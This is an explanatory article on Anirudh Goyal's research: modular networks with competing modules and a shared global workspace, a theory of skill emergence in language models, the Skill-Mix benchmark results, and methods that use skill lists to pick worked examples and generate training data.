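# Anirudh Goyal on modular neural networks, skill emergence and the safety of fine-tuned language models

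## Who Anirudh Goyal is, and his networks of competing modules

Anirudh Goyal is a machine-learning researcher who first worked on neural networks made of modules that compete and share information. He has since moved towards studying the skills of large language models and ways of keeping those models safe after further training. According to his web page from graduate school, he took a bachelor's degree in computer science at IIIT Hyderabad in India, then joined Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, as a student of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. He was also a doctoral researcher for a time at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He later worked at Google DeepMind and then moved to Meta. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, October 2026), on which he is the last author, lists his affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs. The index ML Anthology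 lists 68 publications under *Goyal, Anirudh*, some of which he led. The count includes some workshop versions of conference papers.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs fit the data. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller data set for a particular use. Most older sequence models were recurrent, meaning they took in one item at a time and carried a state forward from step to step. The LSTM is the standard example. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on attention instead.

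Attention lets one part of a network draw selectively on other parts. The receiving part produces a query, which is a list of numbers. Every possible source supplies a key and a value, also lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the more of that source's value gets through:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result is a weighted average of the values.

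Goyal's early papers were about networks that generate data. *Professor Forcing* (2016) trains a recurrent network to behave the same way when it runs on its own output as when it runs on real data; *Z-Forcing* and *Variational Walkback* (both 2017) build randomness into the generating process. *InfoBot* (2019) is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It penalises the agent for using information about its goal, so the agent follows default habits except where the goal matters, such as at a junction in a maze. Those places then guide exploration. *Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an agent a store of past experience to consult while it acts.

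### From the consciousness prior to competing modules

The main line of Goyal's research starts from a paper that Goyal did not write. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, thanked him for early discussions but is the sole author. A prior is an assumption that a learner starts with before it has any data. Bengio's assumption was that a handful of high-level variables, out of the enormous number a mind tracks, is usually enough to make a true or useful statement about the world. In the notation of the paper,

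$$h_t=F(s_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad c_t=C(h_t,c_{t-1},z_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the current observation and $h_t$ is a very large internal state that summarises it together with the recent past. Attention then picks a few elements of $h_t$ to form the small vector $c_t$, the "conscious state", with some random noise $z_t$ so that the choice varies. Bengio's example is a toppling pile of blocks. Predicting every pixel of the fall is hopeless, but whether the blocks land on or off the table is one variable, and often an easy one to predict.

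The paper contains no experiments, and Bengio left open the hard problem that a network which learned what to attend to from predictive accuracy alone would focus on trivially predictable, useless facts. The review *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) traces a later version of the prior to two sources. One is the distinction between fast automatic thinking (System 1) and slow deliberate thinking (System 2), which Daniel Kahneman made popular. The other is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace and reaches all of them.

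Goyal and Bengio (2020) expanded these ideas into a research programme in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data. They argued that more data and computing power are important but not sufficient for human-level AI, and that networks need further biases based on deliberate human thought. They proposed dividing knowledge into separate pieces that a system can recombine, each involving only a few variables of the kind people have words for. When the world changes, usually only one or a few pieces should need relearning. They contrasted $E=mc^2$, which holds whatever else changes, with an equation for a country's steady economic growth, which fits one period but not the next.

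General-purpose language models have since gone further than this argument might have suggested. Shah and colleagues report that their system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved all 30 problems on an advanced Olympiad proof benchmark. This weakens the case that progress had to wait for the biases Goyal and Bengio listed, though it doesn't refute their argument, which concerned learning from few examples under changed conditions. They called it an open question how to combine those biases in a single system.

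*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) had already put one part of the programme into a working network. It split a recurrent network into modules, each with its own state and parameters. The motivating example is a set of bouncing balls, which move independently almost all the time and affect one another only when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network connects all its units to one another and has to learn from data that most of those connections should be zero.

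At each time step, every module uses a query formed from its state to attend to the current input, to which the network has added a dummy row of zeros. The input has little relevance to a module that puts most of its attention on the dummy row. The network activates a fixed number of modules, those that put the least attention on that row. Active modules update their states, while inactive ones keep theirs, $h_{t+1,i}=h_{t,i}$, and so act as memory. The active modules then use a second round of attention to read from all the others, including the inactive ones, which may hold earlier information that has become useful.

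The clearest result came from a copying task, in which the network receives a short string, then a run of blank inputs, and must reproduce the string. Goyal and colleagues trained on 50 blanks and tested on 200. Their modular network still made no measurable error, while the LSTM failed badly (a loss of 3.56 or more) and a Transformer made some errors (a loss of 0.54). Frozen modules should do well at this task because a blank input contains nothing that should change a module's state.

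Results on handwritten digits were more fragile. The networks processed each image pixel by pixel, and were trained on images 14 pixels wide and tested on larger ones. At 24 pixels, a network with four of its six modules active classified 38.1% correctly, against 25.2% for the better LSTM and 22.9% for the Transformer. With five of six active, it scored 22.1%, below both. On Atari games, removing the competition for input made the modular agent much worse, though it still beat the LSTM.

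Several later papers kept this scheme but changed other parts of the design. Sarthak Mittal led *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), which stacks the modules in layers and uses attention to set how much each module takes from the layer below and the layer above. Kanika Madan led *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021), in which the modules adapt quickly to a new task while the attention that selects and connects them changes slowly.

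### The shared workspace, step by step

In all of these networks the modules still exchange information in pairs. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaces this with a small shared memory, modeled on global workspace theory. The paper uses driving as an example, with specialist modules that track the lane markings, adjust the steering, or react to loud noises or a child on the street. An alarm from any specialist has to override the default routine, which is easier if they all read from the same memory.

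The procedure has three steps. First, each of $n$ modules forms a state from the input. In a recurrent network the modules are those just described, while in a Transformer each position in the sequence, such as a word or image patch, counts as a module. The states $h_1,\dots,h_n$ form the rows of a matrix $R$. The workspace is a matrix $M$ with $m$ rows, called slots.

Second, the modules compete to write:

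$$M\leftarrow\text{Attention}(Q,K,V),\qquad Q=MW_Q,\quad K=RW_K,\quad V=RW_V$$

This is the attention formula given earlier, and the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned parameters. The queries come from the slots, so what a slot already holds affects what it takes in next. The keys and values come from the modules. The weights for each slot sum to one, so in the soft version the modules compete only in the sense that a larger share for one means a smaller share for the rest. In the top-k version, only the k modules with the highest scores write to the workspace. A gate then blends the new contents with the old, so the workspace retains information from one stage to the next.

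Third, every module reads, whether or not it managed to write:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\sum_{r=1}^{m}s_{i,r}\,\hat v_r,\qquad s_{i,r}=\text{softmax}_r\left(\frac{\hat q_i\cdot\hat\kappa_r}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

This time the query $\hat q_i$ comes from module $i$, and the key $\hat\kappa_r$ and value $\hat v_r$ come from slot $r$. Each module adds what it has read to its state and applies its own update, and then the cycle repeats.

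The workspace saves computation by reducing the number of match scores. Pairwise attention compares each of $n$ modules with all $n$, which takes $n^2$ scores. With a workspace of $m$ slots, writing takes about $mn$ scores and reading takes another $mn$. If the number of slots stays fixed, doubling the number of modules doubles the number of scores instead of quadrupling it. In one experiment, on spotting equilateral triangles, the network cut each image into 256 patches and used eight slots. For each attention head in a layer, pairwise attention needs about 65,500 scores at that size, while the workspace needs about 4,100.

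### How well it worked

CATER is a set of videos in which objects slide around a six-by-six grid and sometimes cover one another. The task is to name the cell where a target object ends up. The plain Transformer got 70.83% right and the Transformer with a soft-competition workspace got 71.33%. Goyal and colleagues took this as confirmation of their hypothesis, but the gap is half a percentage point and the reported spreads are 0.44 and 0.34. The set-up was also an odd test of a bottleneck, because the Transformer received each video as a sequence of only ten items and the workspace had eight slots, which left little to compress and no computation to save.

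The bouncing-ball results are far more striking. In this task, the network predicts the next frame, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how cleanly it assigns different balls to different modules, with 1 being perfect and 0 being chance. The baseline is SCOFF, an earlier network by Goyal and others whose modules communicate in pairs.

| Workspace | Object separation (ARI) | Prediction error |
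|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues interpret the drop at ten slots as support for the idea that limited capacity helps coordination. The results fit that interpretation, but the method is also very sensitive to the number of slots. Two slots are worse than no workspace, and most of the benefit disappears somewhere between eight and ten. The theory predicts that a limit should help but not how many slots work best, so anyone using the method has to find the number by trial and error.

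For Atari, the team trained agents on one of three games and then fine-tuned them on one of twelve others, making 36 pairs. Agents with a workspace scored higher than the same modular agents without one, by a median ratio of 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. The gain was modest but broader than the CATER result. In a separate task, answering questions about coloured shapes, wiping the workspace at every layer slowed learning considerably, and replacing it with two rounds of ordinary attention lowered performance. Both the memory's persistence and the shared channel therefore seem to matter, at least on that task.

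### Does the workspace do what the theory says?

Better scores show that a workspace helps, but not that the specialised processes *use* what it broadcasts, which is the more specific claim of global workspace theory. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) devised a way to test this claim directly.

Suppose one module stores who holds which object, and another stores where each person is. Asked "Where is the football?", the network answers "room", because Jeff has the football and Jeff is in the room. The first module may have sent the name "Jeff", and the second may have looked up Jeff's location. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is the computation the theory describes. Alternatively, the message may have already contained the answer, and the second module only passed it on, which is relay. Cutting the channel breaks the network in both cases, so this test can't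 distinguish them.

He and Wu instead swap in a message from another input, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. In the original input, Bill is in the hospital. If the receiving module ignores the swapped message, the answer stays "room". If it just relays the message, the answer becomes "kitchen". If it combines the message with its own memory, the answer is "hospital", which is correct in neither input. They first tried the test on small networks built either to relay messages or to combine them with memory, and it classified all 4,096 cases correctly. In their own workspace model, a small language model with 6.9 million parameters, the swap produced the combined answer in 97% of cases.

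Other models gave different results. In one design, a single module could read every record, and the output could also draw on the workspace directly. This model had competition, a limited workspace and a broadcast to all modules, and it answered every question correctly. But the module that could read every record was working out the answers alone, so 2,017 of 2,048 were still right when He and Wu blanked everything the modules received from the workspace, and swapping the broadcast changed none of them.

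Training data mattered as much as design. He and Wu trained two identical networks, but scrambled the receiving module's records while training one of them, so that only the sending module could work out the answer. That network relayed in 511 of 512 cases, and the other recombined in all 512. Measuring accuracy and cutting the channel did not distinguish them, and neither did an ordinary message swap, in which the relayed and recombined answers are the same word. Scrambling the records in only a quarter of the relevant training examples was enough to produce mostly relay.

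Removing a workspace can also make it look less important than it is. He and Wu gave two models a second route between modules and trained them to cope without the workspace. Blanking the workspace then lost only 22 of 512 answers in one model and 6 in the other, but swapping a message still changed 76 and 134 answers, respectively, to the recombined answer.

They also built a version with memory slots in Goyal's style and trained two models with it. Swapping a single message gave the recombined answer in only 235 and 213 of 512 cases, because the slots spread the information over several writes. When He and Wu swapped the sender's first three messages together, the models gave the recombined answer in 432 and 416 cases, about as often as they could answer the recombined question when asked it directly. A slot workspace of this kind can therefore work as the theory describes.

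Nobody has run the swap on Goyal's own networks, so whether they did so is unknown. In the recurrent versions, every module can attend to the whole input, which resembles the design whose broadcast went nearly unused. The Transformer versions are more likely to have done so, because each position starts with only its own patch of the image and information has to cross the workspace for the network to solve the task. Even then, the workspace could be relaying the information or recombining it.

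The same doubt applies to Goyal's recent work on teams of AI agents. In GitSwarm, many workers, each a copy of a language model, tackle a problem through a shared repository where they can read and extend each other's work. On a benchmark that involves rebuilding programs from their documentation, later workers cited 94.7% of contributions as work they had built on. But the workers declare these links themselves, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a declared link does not establish causal influence. Logs provide separate evidence that workers open and use earlier files.

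A workspace may also arise without anyone building it. According to He and Wu, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) found workspace-like representations in pretrained language models and studied their effects later in the computation. He and Wu call these representations the natural next target for the swap test. The test would be harder to apply there because information can travel by many routes in a large pretrained model, while He and Wu's small model has only the routes they gave it.

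None of these results shows that a machine has experiences. Bengio explicitly set aside qualia, the felt quality of experience, and used "consciousness" to mean only the ability to focus on information and make it available for report, reasoning and action. Goyal and colleagues make an even narrower claim, that their workspace helps modules coordinate. To conclude from this that a system has experiences, one must also assume that the right functional organisation is enough for experience, and theorists disagree about that. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report led from Google DeepMind, tried to make the disagreement explicit by combining the evidence about a system with the weight one gives to each kind of theory. For current language models, their illustrative results ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn against treating this as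 an empirical range for the probability of consciousness, because the results depended as much on the choice of theory as on the reading of the evidence.

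## Why larger language models learn to combine skills

Goyal's modular networks can combine information from different modules because he and his colleagues built a channel for it. Ordinary language models have no such channel, yet as they get larger they begin to do tasks that smaller models can't, many of which need several abilities at once. Researchers call this emergence. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Goyal, then at Google DeepMind, proposed a statistical explanation that doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. They noted that new behaviour in a deployed model matters for AI safety, and that sceptics play down this concern by arguing that everything a model does was already in its training data.

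### From prediction errors to misunderstandings

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Some loss is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued in several ways. Excess entropy is the part that remains after subtracting this unavoidable uncertainty. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how the loss falls as models grow. Arora and Goyal use the one that DeepMind researchers found for their Chinchilla models:

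$$L(N,D)=1.61+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty and the other two are the excess. For a model with one billion parameters and ten billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.61, of which 1.00 is excess. Making both ten times larger lowers the total loss by about a fifth, to 2.11, but halves the excess, to 0.50. Goyal said in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, "A very slight reduction in loss gives rise to the machine acquiring competence".

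To connect the excess to understanding, Arora and Goyal use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, but human readers know that it means the councilmen. A multiple-choice question, known as a cloze question, can test whether a model interprets the pronoun correctly by asking who feared violence. Human readers have no uncertainty about the answer, so if a model gives each option a 50% chance, its whole loss on the question, $\log 2$, is excess. Ordinary text doesn't contain such questions, but a model that misreads pronouns will also tend to predict the surrounding words badly, so these mistakes should become rarer as the excess falls.

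To make this link, Arora and Goyal assume that someone could add cloze questions to every text so that the model's average loss on the questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess entropy. They prove a related result only for a very artificial question, which asks whether the next word is on one list or another. They also acknowledge that some skills don't suit the format, such as understanding irony, where one of the answer options would explain the joke.

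### A graph of texts and skills

The theory represents language as a graph, with texts on one side, skills on the other, and a line from each text to every skill it requires. Each text is between a paragraph and a few pages long. An unknown process picks $k$ skills independently at random and produces a text that requires all of them. Understanding Winograd's sentence, for instance, requires pronoun resolution, a grasp of "because", and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. The theory doesn't require a list of the skills or a definition of what combining them means.

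A model's error rate at a skill is the share of texts connected to that skill on which the model makes a mistake. Each mistake counts against all $k$ skills connected to the text, even if the model failed at only one, so the theory tends to underestimate the model's ability.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Its error rate on a particular skill may be higher or lower than 10%, because the mistakes may be concentrated on texts that share certain skills. The model was trained on text from the same source, so which texts it fails on can depend on the graph in ways nobody understands. The proof therefore has to work for every possible set of failed texts.

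The random connections make such a proof possible. When every text draws its skills at random, a large set of texts is very unlikely to rely heavily on the same few skills. Arora and Goyal count the possible sets of failed texts and multiply by the probability that any given set relies that heavily on a few skills. If the product is close to zero, almost certainly no such set exists, and the proof holds whichever texts the model fails.

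Let $\theta$ be the share of texts with mistakes, $\alpha$ the share of skills that the guarantee leaves out, and $\beta$ the number of times by which the error rate of the remaining skills may exceed $\theta$. The central theorem requires that

$$H(\theta)<k\theta\,D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)$$

where

$$H(\theta)=-\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta),\qquad D(p\,\|\,\alpha)=p\log\frac{p}{\alpha}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\alpha}$$

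The left side measures how many sets of failed texts are possible. On the right, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D$ measures how improbable it is that a share $\alpha$ of the skills receives a share $\beta\alpha$ of the connections from the failed texts. When the inequality holds, at least $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$.

Suppose each text needs eight skills, and we leave out a fifth of all skills ($k=8$, $\alpha=0.2$). If the model makes mistakes in 10% of texts, $H(\theta)$ is 0.325 in natural logarithms and $k\theta$ is 0.8, so $D$ has to exceed 0.406. This happens when $\beta$ is above about 3.07, so four in five skills have an error rate of at most about 31%. If the model makes mistakes in only 5% of texts, the bound falls to about 16.5%. These figures are calculated from the theorem, and nobody has measured them on a real model. Without the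 random connections, averaging would guarantee only bounds of 50% and 25%, since no more than a fifth of skills can have five times the average error rate.

The guarantee improves when texts require more skills. With 16 skills per text instead of 8, the 31% bound drops to about 24%. Arora and Goyal conclude that complex text should teach skills more efficiently than simple text if the loss falls equally fast on both.

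### From single skills to combinations of eight

The same theorem covers combinations of skills. Suppose that scaling a model up tenfold halves its loss, so that the share of texts with mistakes falls from $\theta$ to $\theta/2$. If we pair the texts at random and count a pair as failed when the model makes a mistake in either text, at most a share $\theta$ of the pairs fail. Each pair of texts needs $2k$ random skills, which we can treat as $k$ random pairs of skills. The theorem then applies to pairs of skills with the same numbers as before.

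In the example above, the larger model has an error rate of at most 31% on four in five *pairs* of skills, the same guarantee the smaller model had for single skills. More generally, dividing the loss by $j$ gives combinations of $j$ skills the guarantee that single skills had before. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore roughly doubles $j$.

Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model trained on $10^{10}$ tokens that is already good at single skills. Scaling up tenfold three times brings the training data to $10^{13}$ tokens and divides the excess by about eight, so the model should be about as good at most combinations of eight skills as it was at single skills. There are about $2.5\times10^{27}$ such combinations, so the training data could contain only a tiny fraction of them, even if every token began a new eight-skill text.

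### How much the theory explains

The assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. The scaling law describes the loss on *new* text. If skills combine at random, and there are far more combinations than training texts, then almost every new text needs a combination the model has never seen. A model with a low loss on new text must therefore already handle new combinations. The theorem adds a rate of improvement and a limit on how unevenly the mistakes can be spread, but the ability to generalise comes from the scaling law. Arora and Goyal say openly that they use the law to avoid having to explain how training works.

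The argument also depends on skills combining at random, but in real text some skills probably appear together more often than others. Contracts involve legal reasoning and careful definitions, but seldom metaphor. If most texts used a limited number of common combinations, a model could achieve a low loss by learning those and still fail at rare ones. Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing text into clusters, such as news and coding. But they still treat skills as independent within each cluster, and their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls there.

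Other researchers have tried to explain what this theory assumes. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived a scaling law from the learning of individual skills. In their test problem, multitask sparse parity, each input has a code that selects a skill, followed by a string of 32 bits. The skill is to tell whether three particular bits of the string contain an odd or even number of ones. Some skills come up much more often than others.

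In Nam and colleagues' equations, the network learns each skill separately and fairly suddenly, starting with the most common, and these sudden gains add up to a smooth fall in loss. After calibrating the model on one skill, they could predict when a small network would learn each of five skills. But no skill in this problem builds on another, and they acknowledge that their model can't capture complex interactions among skills.

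In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied skills that depend on one another. They trained a small network on two parity tasks and a third whose answer follows from the first two. The network started to learn the third task right after mastering the others. When the third task used unrelated bits, the network learned it much later, so it must have been building on the simpler skills. Liu and colleagues call this sequential learning the domino effect.

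It can also occur between unrelated skills that compete for the same parameters. In the simplest of their models, giving each of $n$ skills its own share of the parameters makes the total learning time proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, which is an argument for the modularity of Goyal's earlier networks. Both rival models are based on toy problems, and neither contradicts Arora and Goyal. But the domino experiments offer evidence about how a network learns to combine skills, which the 2023 theory leaves out.

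### Testing combination with Skill-Mix

Dingli Yu and Simran Kaur led the first large test of the theory's main prediction, *Skill-Mix* (2023), with Arora and Goyal among the co-authors. The team gave a model $j$ random skills and a random topic, and asked for a text of at most $j-1$ sentences that showed all the skills. They used 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping.

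One task was to write about duelling using metaphor, everyday physics, self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most cases to a particular one). OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a boast in which a duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel", says victory is as certain as "an object's fall to the ground" and claims that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. The model needed a second attempt to shorten it to three sentences. Yu and colleagues averaged more than seven minutes per question when they took the four-skill test themselves.

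A second model then graded the text, giving one point for each skill and three more for topic, coherence and length. Each tested model had three attempts at every combination, and only the best one counted. The table gives the percentage of combinations that earned full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader. Strict grading excludes the 17 most common skills and gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name.

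| Model | Grading | $j=2$ | $j=3$ | $j=4$ | $j=5$ | $j=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | Standard | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Strict | 22 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Standard | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Strict | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4 | Strict | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

These scores are dated, as OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since. They broadly agree with the theory but don't test its prediction that $j$ doubles with each tenfold scaling. OpenAI did not publish the training data of its two models. Meta's three LLaMA-2 models are easier to compare because they share their training data. With two skills, the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 5%, 22% and 28%. With three skills, they scored 0%, 5% and 2%, which is too close to zero to show a trend.

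Scores also depended on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B earned full marks on 2% of three-skill combinations when GPT-4 graded it, but 47% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 was biased towards its own family of models, and saw a smaller bias of the same kind in the GPT family, so GPT-4's grades for its own work should be read with some caution. Human grading varied too. Five language researchers disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average, and they were less likely than the models to judge that a text made sense.

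### The dispute over "stochastic parrots"

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch together text they have seen without reference to meaning. Yu and colleagues tested whether models go beyond parroting in a narrower sense, which requires correctly combining skills and a topic that never appeared together in the training data.

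They estimated that an uncommon skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages on average, and a topic in at most 0.22%. They used RedPajama, a public data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, which has fewer than 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a particular topic and set of five skills is at most

$$0.0144^5\times0.0022\times(5\times10^{10})\approx0.07$$

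So no more than about 7% of these combinations should appear in the data, but GPT-4 succeeded with 12% under strict grading. On these figures, more than a third of its successes must have been with combinations that were not in the data.

The margin for the five-skill result is thin, however, because GPT-4 may have had more training data than RedPajama contains. For two trillion tokens, the expected share rises to 11%, the threshold that Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) used in a follow-up paper, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* At a little over 2.1 trillion tokens, the result would no longer be evidence that GPT-4 made new combinations. The six-skill result is far more robust. The expected share is 0.1% and GPT-4 scored 8%, so its training data would have needed almost 100 trillion tokens to contain that many combinations. But the 8% comes from eight successes at most,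 and Yu and colleagues checked the independence of skills only for pairs. If skills tend to occur together, the training data would contain more of the combinations than this calculation estimates.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that this was "the most rigorous method I have seen" of proving that the model does far more than repeat its training data. The question mattered to him because experts who disagree about what models understand won't agree about their dangers. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, found the theory's assumptions reasonable and called this kind of combination "the essence of creativity". Bender declined to comment, citing a lack of time.

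The six-skill result gives Hinton good grounds for saying that GPT-4 produced new combinations, but counting combinations can't settle whether the model understands what it writes. Arora also pointed out that the work concerns originality and doesn't show that what models write is true.

### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao and Kaur led a study, with Goyal again a co-author, that tested whether a little extra training can change how many skills a model can combine, or whether size and training data alone determine it. They had GPT-4 write texts that combined one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 that received full marks, and fine-tuned two small models on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The test used skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, which the models had seen only one at a time.

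With three of these held-out skills, LLaMA-2-13B improved from 4% to 37% and Mistral-7B from 8% to 49%. Mistral-7B also improved from 1% to 26% with four skills, although no training text combined that many. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-13B only on single-skill texts brought it to 5% with three skills, so most of the gain came from learning to combine skills. The result held when a model from a different company, Claude 3 Opus, did the grading.

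Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general ability to combine skills. They note that this goes beyond the 2023 theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts. The result also makes Skill-Mix a weaker measure of what scale alone achieves, since training on about 14,000 examples in the test's format raised the scores so much. Neither model reached the 11% threshold for new five-skill combinations when the test drew on all the uncommon skills. Their best score was 6%, even after some training on four-skill texts.

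Current models can do far more than write three-sentence texts. The GPT-5.5 system that solved all 30 Olympiad problems, for instance, had to combine many skills within a single proof. But in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), every frontier model tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, was less accurate when it had to use a skill within a longer task that mixed several skills. The drops ranged from 4% to 10% and were largest for planning. Accuracy also fell for logic, even though the models were nearly perfect on single-skill logic questions.

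Other experiments suggest what makes combining skills difficult. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that a model working from examples in its prompt has to recognise that a task combines skills and match each skill to the right step. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of longer chains of steps from the difficulties of switching between skills and using results from much earlier steps. Arora and Goyal's theory can't separate these difficulties because it treats a combination as an unordered set of skills.

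## How language models name and reuse their own skills

Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't require a list of the skills it refers to. In later papers, Goyal and his colleagues tried to get such a list from a language model. *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a finding in education research that people can get better at mathematics by learning about their own thinking. Psychologists call this knowledge metacognition. The team asked whether language models have it too, and whether it can improve their answers.

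### Sorting problems by skill

To prepare, GPT-4 labels each training problem with one skill. One problem describes a triangle whose area equals its perimeter and asks for the radius of the circle that fits inside it. GPT-4 labelled it "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation", which is accurate but so specific that hardly any other problem would share it. GPT-4 therefore merges similar labels into broader groups and relabels the problems, and this one became "understanding of triangles". Merging reduced about 5,000 labels to 117 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 500 to 22 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

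For each new problem, the model picks the skill it needs from the merged list and receives solved training problems with that label before it answers. One test problem was to round the cube root of −25 up to the next whole number. GPT-4 picked "exponent and root skills", and its solved examples included one that simplified a cube root and one that added rounded square roots. It calculated the root as about −2.92 and correctly answered −2. When the solved examples came only from the same broad topic, GPT-4 wrote that the cube root of −25 is not a real number and called the expression undefined.

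The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. All the solved examples show their reasoning step by step.

| Solved examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed set for every problem | 93.00 | 42.2 |
| Chosen at random | 92.87 | – |
| Chosen for long solutions | – | 50.30 |
| Same broad topic | – | 50.31 |
| Same skill | 94.31 | 53.88 |
| Same skill, most common of five answers | 95.38 | – |

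Choosing examples by skill label improves the MATH score by almost 12 points over fixed examples, but choosing them by topic or length already achieves most of that gain. The skill labels add 3.6 points over the topic baseline, or about 180 of the 5,000 test problems. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 had little room to improve, the gain over fixed examples is about 17 problems out of 1,300. It is unclear how much today's stronger models would gain from examples chosen by skill.

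The method is limited because it assigns only one skill to each problem. In one case, GPT-4 applied the right counting method but got the number of diagonals in a hexagon wrong, because its examples had covered the main skill but not the secondary one.

### Writing new questions from a skill list

A model can also use a list of skills to write new training data. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used this approach to make data for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a model trained only to continue text into one that answers requests. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to name common topics, the skills each topic needs, and types of query. They then repeatedly drew two skills and a query type at random, and had GPT-4-Turbo write a request that needed both skills, together with a good answer. For instance, "critical thinking and communication" and "virtual and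 system design" produced a request from an IT manager planning an online workspace for remote teams. Extracting the skills cost less than $5, and writing 4,000 examples cost less than $570.

Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on these examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. The fine-tuned model won 42.8% of comparisons after a correction for length, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version won 22.9% and Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, won 40.5%. On WildBench, which penalises bad answers more heavily, the fine-tuned model scored −36.9, ahead of Meta's version at −46.3 but well behind Claude 3 Opus at −21.2. It averaged 7.09 out of 10 on a third benchmark, MT-Bench.

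The training improved how the model presents answers far more than it added new abilities. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model solved 51.1% of problems, compared with 50.0% before fine-tuning and 76.1% for Meta's version. Kaur and colleagues warn that their results look better than they are. The gains stopped at about 4,000 examples.

Naming the skills mattered more than combining them. Trained on 1,000 examples, another small model, Mistral-7B, won 38.3% of comparisons whether each example used one skill or two. This result is somewhat at odds with Arora and Goyal's theory, which suggests that text requiring more skills should teach more. However, answering any realistic request takes many unnamed skills, so the one-skill examples may not have been much simpler than the two-skill ones.

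The team also replaced a fifth of the answers in a set of 2,000 examples with worse ones, to imitate careless crowd workers. One-paragraph answers reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 36.2% to 31.6%, and deliberately sloppy answers reduced it to 24.6%. In an earlier version of the method, which took its skills from existing data sets, sloppy answers reduced the win rate from 31.6% to 0.8%. Kaur and colleagues suggest that a minority of poor answers may help explain why crowdsourced instruction data has worked so badly. They think the newer version suffered less because its other examples were better and partly offset the poor ones, but say this needs further study.

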